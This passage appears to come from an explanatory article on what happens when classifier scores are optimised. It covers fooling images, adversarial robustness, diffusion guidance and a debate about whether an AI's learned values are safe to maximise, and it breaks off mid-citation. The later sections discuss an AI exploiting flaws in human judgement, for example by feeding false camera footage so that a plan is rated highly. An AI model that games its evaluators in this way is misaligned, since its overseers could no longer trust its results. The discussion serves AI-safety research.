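If a change makes an input a thousand times rarer both inside and outside the category, the odds that the input belongs to the category stay the same, so the objective does not penalise the change. The result also depends on the other categories being considered. An image that is almost certainly a dog rather than a cat may not be almost certainly a dog rather than a wolf.

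### Two overlapping categories

Suppose two equally common categories each produce a single number. Category c follows a Gaussian centred at +1 and the other follows a Gaussian centred at −1, both with standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the odds is then 2x, so

p(c|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

At x = 1, the centre of category c, the category probability is 0.88. At x = 5 it is 0.99995, but the class density is about 3,000 times lower, and only about one member of c in 32,000 has an x that large. The category probability keeps rising as x grows, so it has no maximum, and a search for one would continue outwards until something stopped it.

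The classifier in this example is exact, so, as with the coins, the failure isn't due to model error.

With more dimensions, a search can also leave most of the input unchanged. Suppose an image has 3,072 values and the two categories differ only in the first. The category probability then doesn't depend on the other 3,071 values, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. A search that starts from random noise would push the first value to an extreme and leave the rest as noise.

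### Fooling images

Real classifiers also make errors, and a search can exploit them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm that stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each category. It repeatedly picks a stored image, changes it at random, and keeps the result if it scores higher than the stored image for any category.

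For a network trained on handwritten digits, the algorithm needed fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that looked nothing like digits but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% probability. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, was harder to fool by changing individual pixels. After 20,000 rounds the median probability was only about 22%, though for 45 categories the algorithm found images resembling static to which AlexNet gave a probability of at least 99%. When the algorithm built images out of regular patterns instead, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds.

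Many of the patterned images contained a feature that distinguishes their category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Some images repeated one feature many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the category probability slightly. This resembles the two-Gaussian example, where a number scores higher than a typical member of its category if it is further from the other category than almost any real member is.

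Static is harder to explain this way. If static never appears in any of the 1,000 categories, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and the training photographs don't determine the answer either. The network's near certainty comes from how it happens to generalise to unfamiliar images.

Comparing networks gives some evidence of errors specific to one network. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images using one network, then tested them on a second with the same design and training data but different random starting values. The two networks gave about 64% of the images the same label, far more than chance, so the search exploited something that both had learned. But for 97% of those images, the network used in the search gave the higher probability. Averaging three networks of different designs didn't prevent the problem, and the algorithm still found images that scored at least 90% in 231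 categories.

The team also tried retraining the networks with an extra category for fooling images. With the digit network, the algorithm still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining. With the photograph network, one round cut the median probability assigned to the algorithm's images from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made from the same kinds of pattern into the extra category. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of the images, which wouldn't necessarily help against a search that produces a different style.

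Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model of p(x) might help by identifying fooling images as improbable. No generative model of the time could handle such varied photographs. Later models can, but they often give blank or smooth images a high likelihood.

Following the gradient also finds fooling images. An earlier method by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman started from a blank or average image and followed the gradient of a category's score, with a penalty on large pixel values. The results contained recognisable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment and reached a category probability of 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images. A stronger penalty made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the probability. The penalty acts as a very crude log p(x), because a squared penalty corresponds to the log-density of a Gaussian.

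In 2015, Google engineers made this kind of optimisation famous with DeepDream. It starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever patterns a chosen layer of the network detects, so clouds fill with eyes and animal faces. *MAGIC* (2022) describes a later method, inspired by DeepDream, that produces images for training one network to imitate another.

### Classifiers that resist small changes

Training a classifier determines its answers on the training images but constrains much less how those answers change nearby. Suppose the log-probability of a category has a ripple that changes it by at most 0.001 and repeats every 0.0001 units. The ripple hardly affects accuracy, but its slope reaches about 63, enough to overwhelm any useful gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily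 without affecting its accuracy or training loss.

*Adversarial training* controls the classifier's behaviour around each training image as well. For each image x, the program searches for a small change δ, no larger than ε, that most reduces the probability of the correct category. It then trains the network to do well on the changed image, which amounts to minimising the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log p(c|x + δ)

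*Randomised smoothing* has a similar effect by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averaging the classifier's answers, so that a very fine ripple cancels out.

Images that maximise the category scores of these robust classifiers look much more like the category. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used one adversarially trained classifier per dataset to generate images, fill in missing parts and turn one kind of object into another, only by following the gradient to raise category scores.

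Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, compared three classifiers. Following the gradient of an ordinary classifier produced a grainy version of the starting image, while adversarially trained and smoothed classifiers both produced visible features of the target category. Smoothing with more noise tended to produce a single object rather than features scattered around the image.

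The images were still not typical members of the category. A synthesised solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. Some of the images' resemblance to the category came from the starting point, which Kaur and colleagues drew from a Gaussian fitted to real images of that category. This simple model of p(x|c) already gave the starting image roughly the right colours and layout.

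Robustness reduces model error but doesn't change what the objective measures. In the two-Gaussian example, adversarial training of a linear classifier with input changes of up to 0.5 halves the slope of the log-odds, from 2 to 1. The category probability at x = 5 falls to 0.993, but it is still higher than at x = 1 and keeps rising towards 1 as x increases.

Robust classifiers seem to rely more on features that people use. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who searched for changes to images that would alter a robust classifier's label. The changes measured up to 30, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. These changes also altered how people categorised the images, but random changes of the same size did not. A later section explains the dispute over what such results imply for advanced AI.

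Researchers don't agree on why robustness has this effect. *MAGIC* reports one conjecture that adversarial training makes a network learn higher-level features, and another that it keeps the gradients closer to the directions in which real images vary.

More recent work adds the missing p(x). A classifier computes a score f_c(x) for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. A *joint energy-based model* uses this level to represent the density of the image:

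log p(x) = log Σ e^(f_c(x)) + constant

where the sum is over the categories. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines this idea with adversarial training. It trains the network to give real images a high density and adversarial ones a low density, with the aim of making one network accurate, robust and able to generate images. A search could then use the category's own score, which represents log p(x|c) up to a constant, instead of the category probability.

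### Face neurons in monkeys

Similar searches work on biological neurons. Some neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) recorded from such neurons while an algorithm repeatedly altered images to increase the neurons' activity. A neural network generated the images, so the search was limited to images the network could produce.

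The resulting images drove face neurons about as strongly as real faces did. One neuron fired 64 times per second above its resting rate for its evolved images, compared with 26 for human faces. But when people rated how face-like the evolved images were on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.6. Objects such as chairs and cars averaged 1.2, and photographs of faces averaged 4.9. The generator's limitations don't fully explain the low ratings, since its closest copies of real faces averaged 3.1.

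Among natural images, the neurons responded more to those that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. This relationship did not hold for the images the search found. People still rated these evolved images as slightly more face-like than images evolved for other neurons.

Bardon and colleagues note that monkeys might see the images differently from the human raters, and that a group of neurons might carry information that a single neuron lacks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a monkey would mistake the images for faces. It does show that an indicator of faces can be useful on natural images but unreliable on images found by searching for a high value of that indicator, although the indicator here was a neuron's firing rate, not a category probability.

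### Guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models usually combine a category signal with a model of ordinary images, a technique called *guidance*. At each denoising step, the program follows

(gradient of log p(x)) + w · (gradient of log p(c|x))

where w is the guidance weight. This sum is the gradient of the logarithm of p(x) · p(c|x)^w, so people usually describe guidance as sampling from the distribution

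p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)^w

When w = 0, this is the distribution of all images, and when w = 1, it is p(x|c). As w grows, the formula gives more weight to images with a high category probability, and in the limit only the images that maximise this probability remain, if there are any.

In the two-Gaussian example, the median of p_w is 1 when w = 1, 1.8 when w = 10 and 2.6 when w = 100. The factor p(x) therefore strongly limits how far the search goes. Even at w = 100, about 6% of ordinary members of the category lie beyond that median.

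Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a classifier on noisy images and used its gradient to guide a diffusion model. They first guided a model that had no category labels. Giving the gradient a weight of 1 should have sampled from p(x|c), but the classifier gave the finished images only about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended category, and they didn't look like it. Raising the weight to 10 brought the probability close to 100% and produced recognisable corgis. Exact models wouldn't have needed the larger weight, so it must have been compensating for errors in the models.

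The table shows the results of guiding a model already trained with category labels. Such a model counts as w = 1 before the classifier adds anything. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones. FID measures the distance between the real and generated images, so lower is better.

| Weight w | Precision | Recall | FID |
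|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 10.94 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 4.59 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 9.11 |

More guidance made individual images more realistic, but the images covered less of the variety in real photographs. FID depends on both, so it was best at the middle guidance weight.

Following a classifier's gradient can also produce fooling images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) therefore uses an adversarially trained classifier that accounts for the noise level. People comparing pairs of images clearly preferred its results to those from ordinary classifier guidance. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses adversarial training for the same reason.

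Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier altogether. They trained one network both with and without category labels by randomly hiding the label during training. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(c|x) is the difference between the gradients of log p(x|c) and log p(x), so the guided gradient becomes

w · (gradient of log p(x|c)) + (1 − w) · (gradient of log p(x))

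When w is above 1, the second term is negative, so the program moves away from images that are probable in general.

This method produced the same trade-off. On 128 by 128 pixel ImageNet photographs, FID improved from 7.27 at w = 1 to 2.43 at w = 1.3, then worsened to 21.53 at w = 5. Over the same range, the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier recognises images with confidence, rose from 82 to 421. Strongly guided images were less varied and had saturated colours. Since the method uses no classifier's gradient, Ho and Salimans concluded that guidance doesn't get its high scores by fooling a classifier.

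Later models show similar effects. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a weight of 1.5 improved the FID of the DiT-XL/2 model from 9.62 to 2.27. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that raising the weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in a version of Stable Diffusion made its images less varied.

### What guidance actually samples

Guidance doesn't sample exactly from p(x) · p(c|x)^w, even with perfect networks. To do so, it would need the gradient of a noised version of that distribution. Instead, it adds noise to the original distributions and then applies the weight, which gives a different result.

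*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives the difference. For a noisy image x_t that could have come from many clean images x₀, the correct distribution is proportional to

p(x_t) · E[p(c|x₀)^w]

where E is the average over those clean images. Guidance uses

p(x_t) · (E[p(c|x₀)])^w

Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a clean image that certainly belongs to the category or from one that certainly doesn't. If we raise each clean image's category probability (1 or 0) to the power w = 10 and then average the results, we get 0.5. If we average first and then raise to that power, we get 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Guidance uses the second value, so it steers much too strongly away from noisy images whose category is still uncertain.

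The two-Gaussian example shows how far this can move the samples. Let a be the strength of the signal, which rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished sample. With exact gradients and a deterministic sampler, each sample starts as a draw from a standard Gaussian and moves according to

dx/da = 1 + 2(w − 1) · q

where q is the probability, given the noisy x, that it belongs to the other category. When w = 1, every sample moves by exactly 1, which gives the correct distribution. When w is larger, there is an extra push proportional to q. At high noise levels q is close to one half for every sample, so the push is strong even for samples that would have ended up in the right category anyway. Nothing later pulls them back.

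Solving this equation numerically gives the medians in the last column.

| Weight w | Median under the formula | Median with deterministic guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 10.2 |

Only about one in 190 members of the category lies beyond 3.6, and fewer than one in 10^19 lies beyond 10.2. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for these two Gaussians and a large weight, nearly all samples end up beyond roughly the square root of the weight.

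They also consider two categories confined to separate intervals. Every member then belongs to its category with probability 1, so by the formula, raising the weight above 1 should change nothing. But guidance still pushes nearly all samples towards the end of the interval furthest from the other category, because noise makes the categories overlap during generation.

Network errors can make this worse. In the interval example, a strongly guided sample overshoots the far end of the interval before returning, which takes it through a region that training rarely covers. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, however small the average error, there are cases in which a large enough guidance weight leaves nearly all samples outside the data's range. This may help explain why very strong guidance distorts images.

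The result also depends on the sampler. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, worked out a case where all images follow a Gaussian with variance 2 and the category follows one with variance 1, both centred at zero. With a guidance weight of w = 5, the formula gives a variance of 0.33. A sampler that adds noise at each step gives 0.22, and a deterministic one gives 0.06. Without guidance, the two samplers would produce the same distribution.

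Bradley and Nakkiran also show that guidance with added noise is equivalent to alternating between two steps. One denoises the image slightly according to p(x|c), and the other moves it randomly towards a distribution at the same noise level, sharpened with a weight of 2w − 1. Guidance is therefore still a form of sampling at any finite weight, but the program doesn't stay at each noise level long enough to reach the sharpened distribution.

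*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found the same mismatch outside continuous images, in models that generate by filling in blanks.

These analyses assume an accurate model of all images, which real systems may lack. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that images generated without a prompt are usually much worse than those generated with one. They therefore represent the unprompted model as a single Gaussian and the prompted one as a mixture of several clusters. In this setting, guidance exaggerates what distinguishes each cluster from the average image and concentrates samples around the image the guided model would produce from a starting noise of zero.

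They tested the second prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, an image generator, using prompts whose results split about evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. Starting from exactly zero noise often produced flawed images, so they removed only the coarse structure of the noise to find the version the generator favoured. That version became more common as the guidance weight increased, but even strong guidance left some variety, as the theory predicts.

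If guidance works mainly by correcting for a poor unprompted model, better models may need less of it. Pfrommer and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

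## Do realistic generated faces show that a learned concept is safe to optimise?

Image generators draw convincing faces, but a search for the image that a classifier scores highest can produce something unrecognisable. People cite both facts in a dispute about advanced AI. Some researchers hope to train an AI to recognise what people value and then have it act on what it has learned. If a network can learn what faces look like, perhaps it can learn human values too. Whether it would be safe for the AI to act on those learned values depends partly on whether it samples its actions, as a generator samples faces, or searches for the action that scores highest.

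### Smiles as a measure of happiness

The dispute began when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then use these recognisers as their built-in values and learn to do whatever made people happy. Hibbard warned against reducing those values to a single number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

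Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that fake people might satisfy the recogniser just as well as real ones. A message that Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered describes a world full of microscopic mannequins. Yudkowsky argued that the plan would appear to work until the AI had the physical power to replace people with mannequins. Later versions of the argument used molecular smiley faces instead.

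Hibbard (2006) replied that by the time anyone could build such a machine, its recognisers would be more accurate than people and would not be fooled by smiley faces. Yudkowsky thought the problem applied to learning from labelled examples in general, but Hibbard argued that this relied on specific cases, such as primitive neural networks. In *Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard then challenged critics to describe a failure in which the machine recognises emotions as accurately as any human and keeps relearning how to do so.

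In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that labelled examples can't determine what the machine learns. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Each label rules out half of the remaining ways, but doesn't determine how any other image should be classified. If the training photographs show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits them as well as a rule that doesn't. Which rule the machine learns depends on its learning method.

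This argument means that success on ordinary photographs can't guarantee the right answer for something very different. It doesn't show that the machine would learn the wrong rule, because the same counting applies to cats, and networks recognise cats in photographs they have never processed.

*Magical Categories* also gives an argument that holds even if the recogniser makes no mistakes. An AI that identified smiles exactly as Hibbard would could still maximise them by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. The fault would then be in the objective, because a smile is only a sign of happiness. A machine that reads emotions accurately would avoid this failure, but it might still keep everyone happy with drugs, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2003.

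In 2004, Hibbard revised the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could manufacture things that resemble people agreeing. He still used the smiley faces in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) to illustrate how an AI that learns values from examples could seem safe at first.

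### Would a learner leave out the nose?

Yudkowsky had also argued that human values are fragile. For example, if an AI valued everything people care about except avoiding boredom, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks wrong. But trained generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom. Networks trained on many examples tend to make smaller mistakes.

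Small mistakes in an AI's learned values may be acceptable. Grace points out that people's values already differ, so an AI's values could differ from one person's by a similar amount without making the future worse than another person would. More training data should also reduce the difference. Grace makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the intended values, because its real goals could be almost anything.

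In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis agrees that leaving out one crucial thing now seems less likely. Language models put adjectives in the usual English order, as in "big red ball", although their designers never programmed the rule.

Realistic generated faces are good evidence that a network has learned the main features of a face. They are weaker evidence about how an AI would behave, because an AI could predict what people value as accurately as it predicts chemical reactions and still pursue something else. Even if its goal did come from what it had learned about human values, that goal would still have to give sensible scores to plans unlike any in the training data.

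### What is the most face-like image?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares replied to Grace that the image a model rates as most face-like doesn't look human. That description could refer to several different images.

Some defenders of Grace's analogy pointed to the ordinary face that a generator usually draws when its random input is zero. Zero is the most probable input, but the face it produces isn't necessarily the most probable image or the one a classifier scores highest.

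Soares's point is about the image that would score highest on a network that rates faces. The earlier fooling-image results make it plausible that this image would look strange, at least for an ordinary classifier. The closest evidence about faces comes from the monkey experiment, in which a search evolved images to activate face neurons and the results looked little like faces to people.

Another candidate for the judge is the discriminator, the network that a generative adversarial network uses during training to tell real photographs from generated ones. If it sees equal numbers of each, the ideal discriminator gives an image x the score

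D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_real is the distribution of real photographs and p_gen is the generator's. The score is therefore highest for images that the generator produces too rarely, which aren't necessarily the best examples of faces. If the generator were perfect, every face would score exactly one half. So even a perfect discriminator doesn't measure how face-like an image is.

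Soares's reply is compatible with Grace's main observation, since a network can learn to produce typical faces without being able to score every possible image sensibly. They disagree about which of these abilities an AI would need to act on human values.

### Small errors and rare errors

One defence of Grace's analogy is that nobody generates faces by maximising a classifier's score, so it hardly matters that the method fails. Critics answered that pursuing a goal differs from drawing a face, since someone who wants an excellent essay isn't looking for a typical one. If a system searches through many plans and carries out the highest-scoring one, the scores have to be reliable for whatever plans it finds.

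Some errors in the scores do no harm. Let U(x) be the true value of a plan x and V(x) the learned score, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If x* is the best plan and x′ is the plan with the highest learned score, then

U(x′) ≥ V(x′) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

Choosing by the learned score therefore loses at most 2ε, however powerful the search is. This supports Grace's point about small differences in values, but the bound holds only if the error is small for every plan. A low average error is much easier to achieve but doesn't guarantee the bound.

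Suppose the quality of plans follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an independent Gaussian error with the same mean and standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 100 random plans has an average quality of 1.8, and the highest-scoring of a million averages 3.4. With errors like these, searching more produces better plans, although their scores tend to be higher than their actual quality.

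Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 has a quality of −20 but receives a score of 20. A search through 100 plans will include such a plan about 1% of the time, but a search through a million will almost certainly include one and choose it. Testing the scorer on 1,000 random plans would miss the problem nine times in ten.

The calculation doesn't show that a real scorer of plans would make such errors, but there is reason to expect some because people can misjudge the plans they label. If people rated plans for guarding a building by watching camera footage afterwards, they would give high ratings both to a plan that kept burglars out and to one that fed false footage to the cameras. A network could learn to predict these ratings perfectly and still recommend tampering with the cameras.

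A face generator has done its job if people can't tell its faces from photographs, but a plan can look successful and still have failed.

### Choosing plans by sampling

An AI might avoid extreme plans by sampling from the plans that succeed instead of searching for the best one. If c stands for success, this means drawing a plan x from

p(x|c) = p(x) · p(c|x) / p(c)

where p(x) is the distribution of ordinary plans and p(c|x) is the learned probability that a plan succeeds. Image generators use the same idea to draw a picture that matches a prompt. Supporters of this approach argue that it would fail differently from maximisation. A planner with a poor scorer would produce a realistic plan for the wrong outcome, much as an image generator might draw a convincing corpse when someone asked for a happy person.

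Sampling limits the scorer's influence. Because p(c|x) can't exceed 1, conditioning on success can multiply a plan's probability by at most 1/p(c). Suppose one ordinary plan in 1,000 counts as a success, and one plan in a billion is a disaster that the scorer mistakes for a success. The planner would then choose a disaster at most once in a million draws on average.

The protection disappears for very difficult goals. Suppose only one ordinary plan in a trillion succeeds, while one in a billion fails but is scored as a success. These failures would outnumber the successes by 1,000 to 1, so a planner that samples perfectly would choose a failure 99.9% of the time, even though it isn't maximising anything.

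If the AI learns what ordinary plans look like by imitating people, it will mostly propose plans that people would think of, including mistaken ones. Critics of the face analogy argue that this would limit how capable the AI could become, since there are no examples of superhuman plans to imitate. The limit isn't strict, because an AI could work faster than people, choose the best of many attempts, or combine familiar steps into a plan that nobody has tried.

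The AI could instead learn from plans simulated with its own model of the world. This would make it less limited by human ideas, but its scorer would have to judge plans unlike those people had labelled. One critic predicted a similar problem for images: a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces would struggle to draw good faces, however strongly a classifier guided it. The critic did not test this prediction, but it illustrates why staying close to familiar examples might conflict with finding something new.

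### Can the scorer improve along with the planner?

Generative adversarial networks produce good faces partly because the discriminator, which judges the generator's images, keeps learning. If only the generator kept training, it could learn to exploit any fixed errors in the discriminator's scores. One participant in the debate compared this to *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates how good they are. If the critic stops learning from real outcomes, the actor can learn actions that the critic rates highly but that work badly.

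Defenders of the analogy replied that developers could keep retraining the scorer as the planner improved, as they do with a discriminator. This is a reasonable answer when correct labels are available. A discriminator's labels can be generated automatically, because they only record whether each image came from the generator. To label a plan, someone has to find out whether it was good, which may be difficult even after the plan has been carried out.

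Retraining also requires mistakes to be survivable. A deformed face does almost no harm, and developers can use it to improve the next version. But if an AI had a one-in-a-million chance of making a catastrophic mistake in each decision, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a million independent decisions would be about 63%. An error rate that would be excellent for a face generator could therefore be unacceptable for an AI that controls something important.

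Perhaps nobody would build a system that maximises an unreliable score. Developers avoid that method for images because the results are bad, and they might avoid it for plans for the same reason. Grace makes the related argument that customers would prefer less goal-directed systems if strongly goal-directed ones caused harmful side effects, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

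Grace describes a household robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". Together, the rules might keep a house tidy without the robot ever searching for a new way to do so. Such a robot has no score to exploit, and nothing about it would push it to become a maximiser.

This is a serious objection to the assumption that capable AI must maximise a score, but it works best for familiar tasks. If nobody has yet achieved a goal, a system that reliably achieves it has to find a method that people haven't used. Competition could also make goals harder to achieve. An AI that places political advertisements might easily beat an ordinary campaign, but not a rival with the same AI, so both sides would have reason to want a stronger one.

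Developers might also fail to notice the harm in time, and customers can't avoid a side effect they don't know about. Maximising an image classifier produces results that look wrong immediately, but a planner that exploits gaps in human judgement would produce results that look good, and it might do so only after becoming capable enough to find those gaps.

### Can training remove the errors?

Maximising a learned score would be much safer if the score were reliable even on inputs chosen to exploit it. Davis calls how far this is possible a potential crux, and describes a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky expected learned functions to contain "weird squiggles", unusual inputs that get the wrong answer. He thought a powerful search would find them, and no realistic amount of extra computing would remove them all. Christiano guessed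 that a large enough network with enough data could probably become robust through adversarial training.

An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows why squiggles are hard to detect. They trained a network to tell which of two high-dimensional spheres a point lay on, one with a radius of 1 and the other 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random ones. But its learned boundary was a stretched sphere that crossed the real ones in many directions, so it would misclassify some points on both. A search could find these points, although random sampling practically never did.

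*Ironing Out the Squiggles* also describes evidence that some apparent errors reflect real patterns that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on altered images with the wrong labels. For example, an image labelled "bicycle" might be a photograph of a bird, altered slightly so that another classifier identified it as a bicycle. The network still performed well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help distinguish real birds from real bicycles.

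If so, the network has learned something true about photographs but uses different evidence than people do. Training it on additional ordinary photographs might not correct this, because the patterns predict the right labels in those too. Someone who maximised the network's score could still get an image full of these patterns with no visible bicycle.

Adversarial training can bring a network's judgements closer to people's. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits this way, then searched for changes that would fool it. A person would often recognise the changes that worked, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it look like a 4 or a 7. This result and the experiment in which changes aimed at a robust classifier also altered people's answers led Davis to suggest that removing the squiggles may be feasible.

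These results support Christiano's view for small changes to images, but they don't settle the question for plans. Madry and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of attack still work on their classifiers. Adversarial training also needs a rule for labelling the altered inputs. A developer can assume that a photo of a bird still shows a bird after a tiny change to its pixels. No similar rule covers plans, because changing one digit in a bank transfer or one ingredient in a medicine can completely change the outcome.

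A network that judged plans exactly as people do might still not be safe to maximise. Carefully chosen changes to an image can mislead people too, so a powerful search might find plans that exploit the errors in human judgement that the network had copied.

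## Which rules for choosing outputs are safer than maximising, and what do they cost?

A system can use an unreliable score without searching for the output that scores highest. Several rules start from a base distribution of ordinary outputs and limit how far the score can shift that distribution. To compare them, suppose one in a million outputs from the base distribution is harmful, and the scorer mistakenly gives harmful outputs the highest scores. A maximiser would then always produce a harmful output.

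### Sampling

Sampling from the base distribution doesn't use the score, so the harm rate stays at one in a million. But it doesn't lower the rate of harm either. If the code a model learns from often contains a particular security flaw, the model's samples will contain that flaw about as often. Such code is typical, so a test for anomalies is unlikely to reject it.

Sampling from a class-conditional distribution, such as that of working programs, can multiply the harm rate by at most 1/p(c), where p(c) is the fraction of ordinary outputs that belong to the class. The same limit applies to the planner that samples successful plans. If one ordinary output in 50 belongs to the class, a harm rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 20,000. A guidance weight above 1 loosens this limit.

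### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser* makes more use of the score. It ranks outputs from best to worst, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draws at random from that part. With q = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser. Jessica Taylor proposed the method while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal.

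Apart from ties at the threshold, each output in the top fraction has probability p(x)/q, and every other output has probability zero. No output therefore becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before. If h(x) is the harm an output does, and is never negative, then

average harm = Σ P(x) · h(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(x) · h(x)

where P is the quantiliser's distribution. With q = 0.01, the harm rate is at most 100 times one in a million, or one in 10,000. It reaches that level only if all the harmful outputs are in the top 1%. If the score has nothing to do with harm, the rate stays at one in a million.

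This bound holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful, and it can't be tightened without lowering the average score. A rule that guarantees at most 1/q times the base harm, whatever the harm turns out to be, can't make any output more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution. A quantiliser gets the highest average score within that limit by raising the highest-scoring outputs to the limit and dropping the rest.

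A known weakness of accepting any plan that is good enough is that building a maximiser might qualify. A quantiliser could also choose that plan, but with at most 1/q times the plan's probability under the base distribution.

The guarantee weakens when a system makes many linked decisions. Suppose a disaster requires the same bad choice three times in a row, and the base distribution makes that choice 1% of the time, so sampling from it causes the disaster once in a million attempts. If the bad choice scores highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 makes it every time, and the disaster is certain. Quantilising over complete three-step plans would keep the rate to one in 10,000, but the system would have to choose all three steps together.

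MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If people's everyday decisions carry large risks offset by equally large benefits, a quantiliser might multiply the risks by 100 without multiplying the benefits.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantization for mitigating specification-gaming?*|
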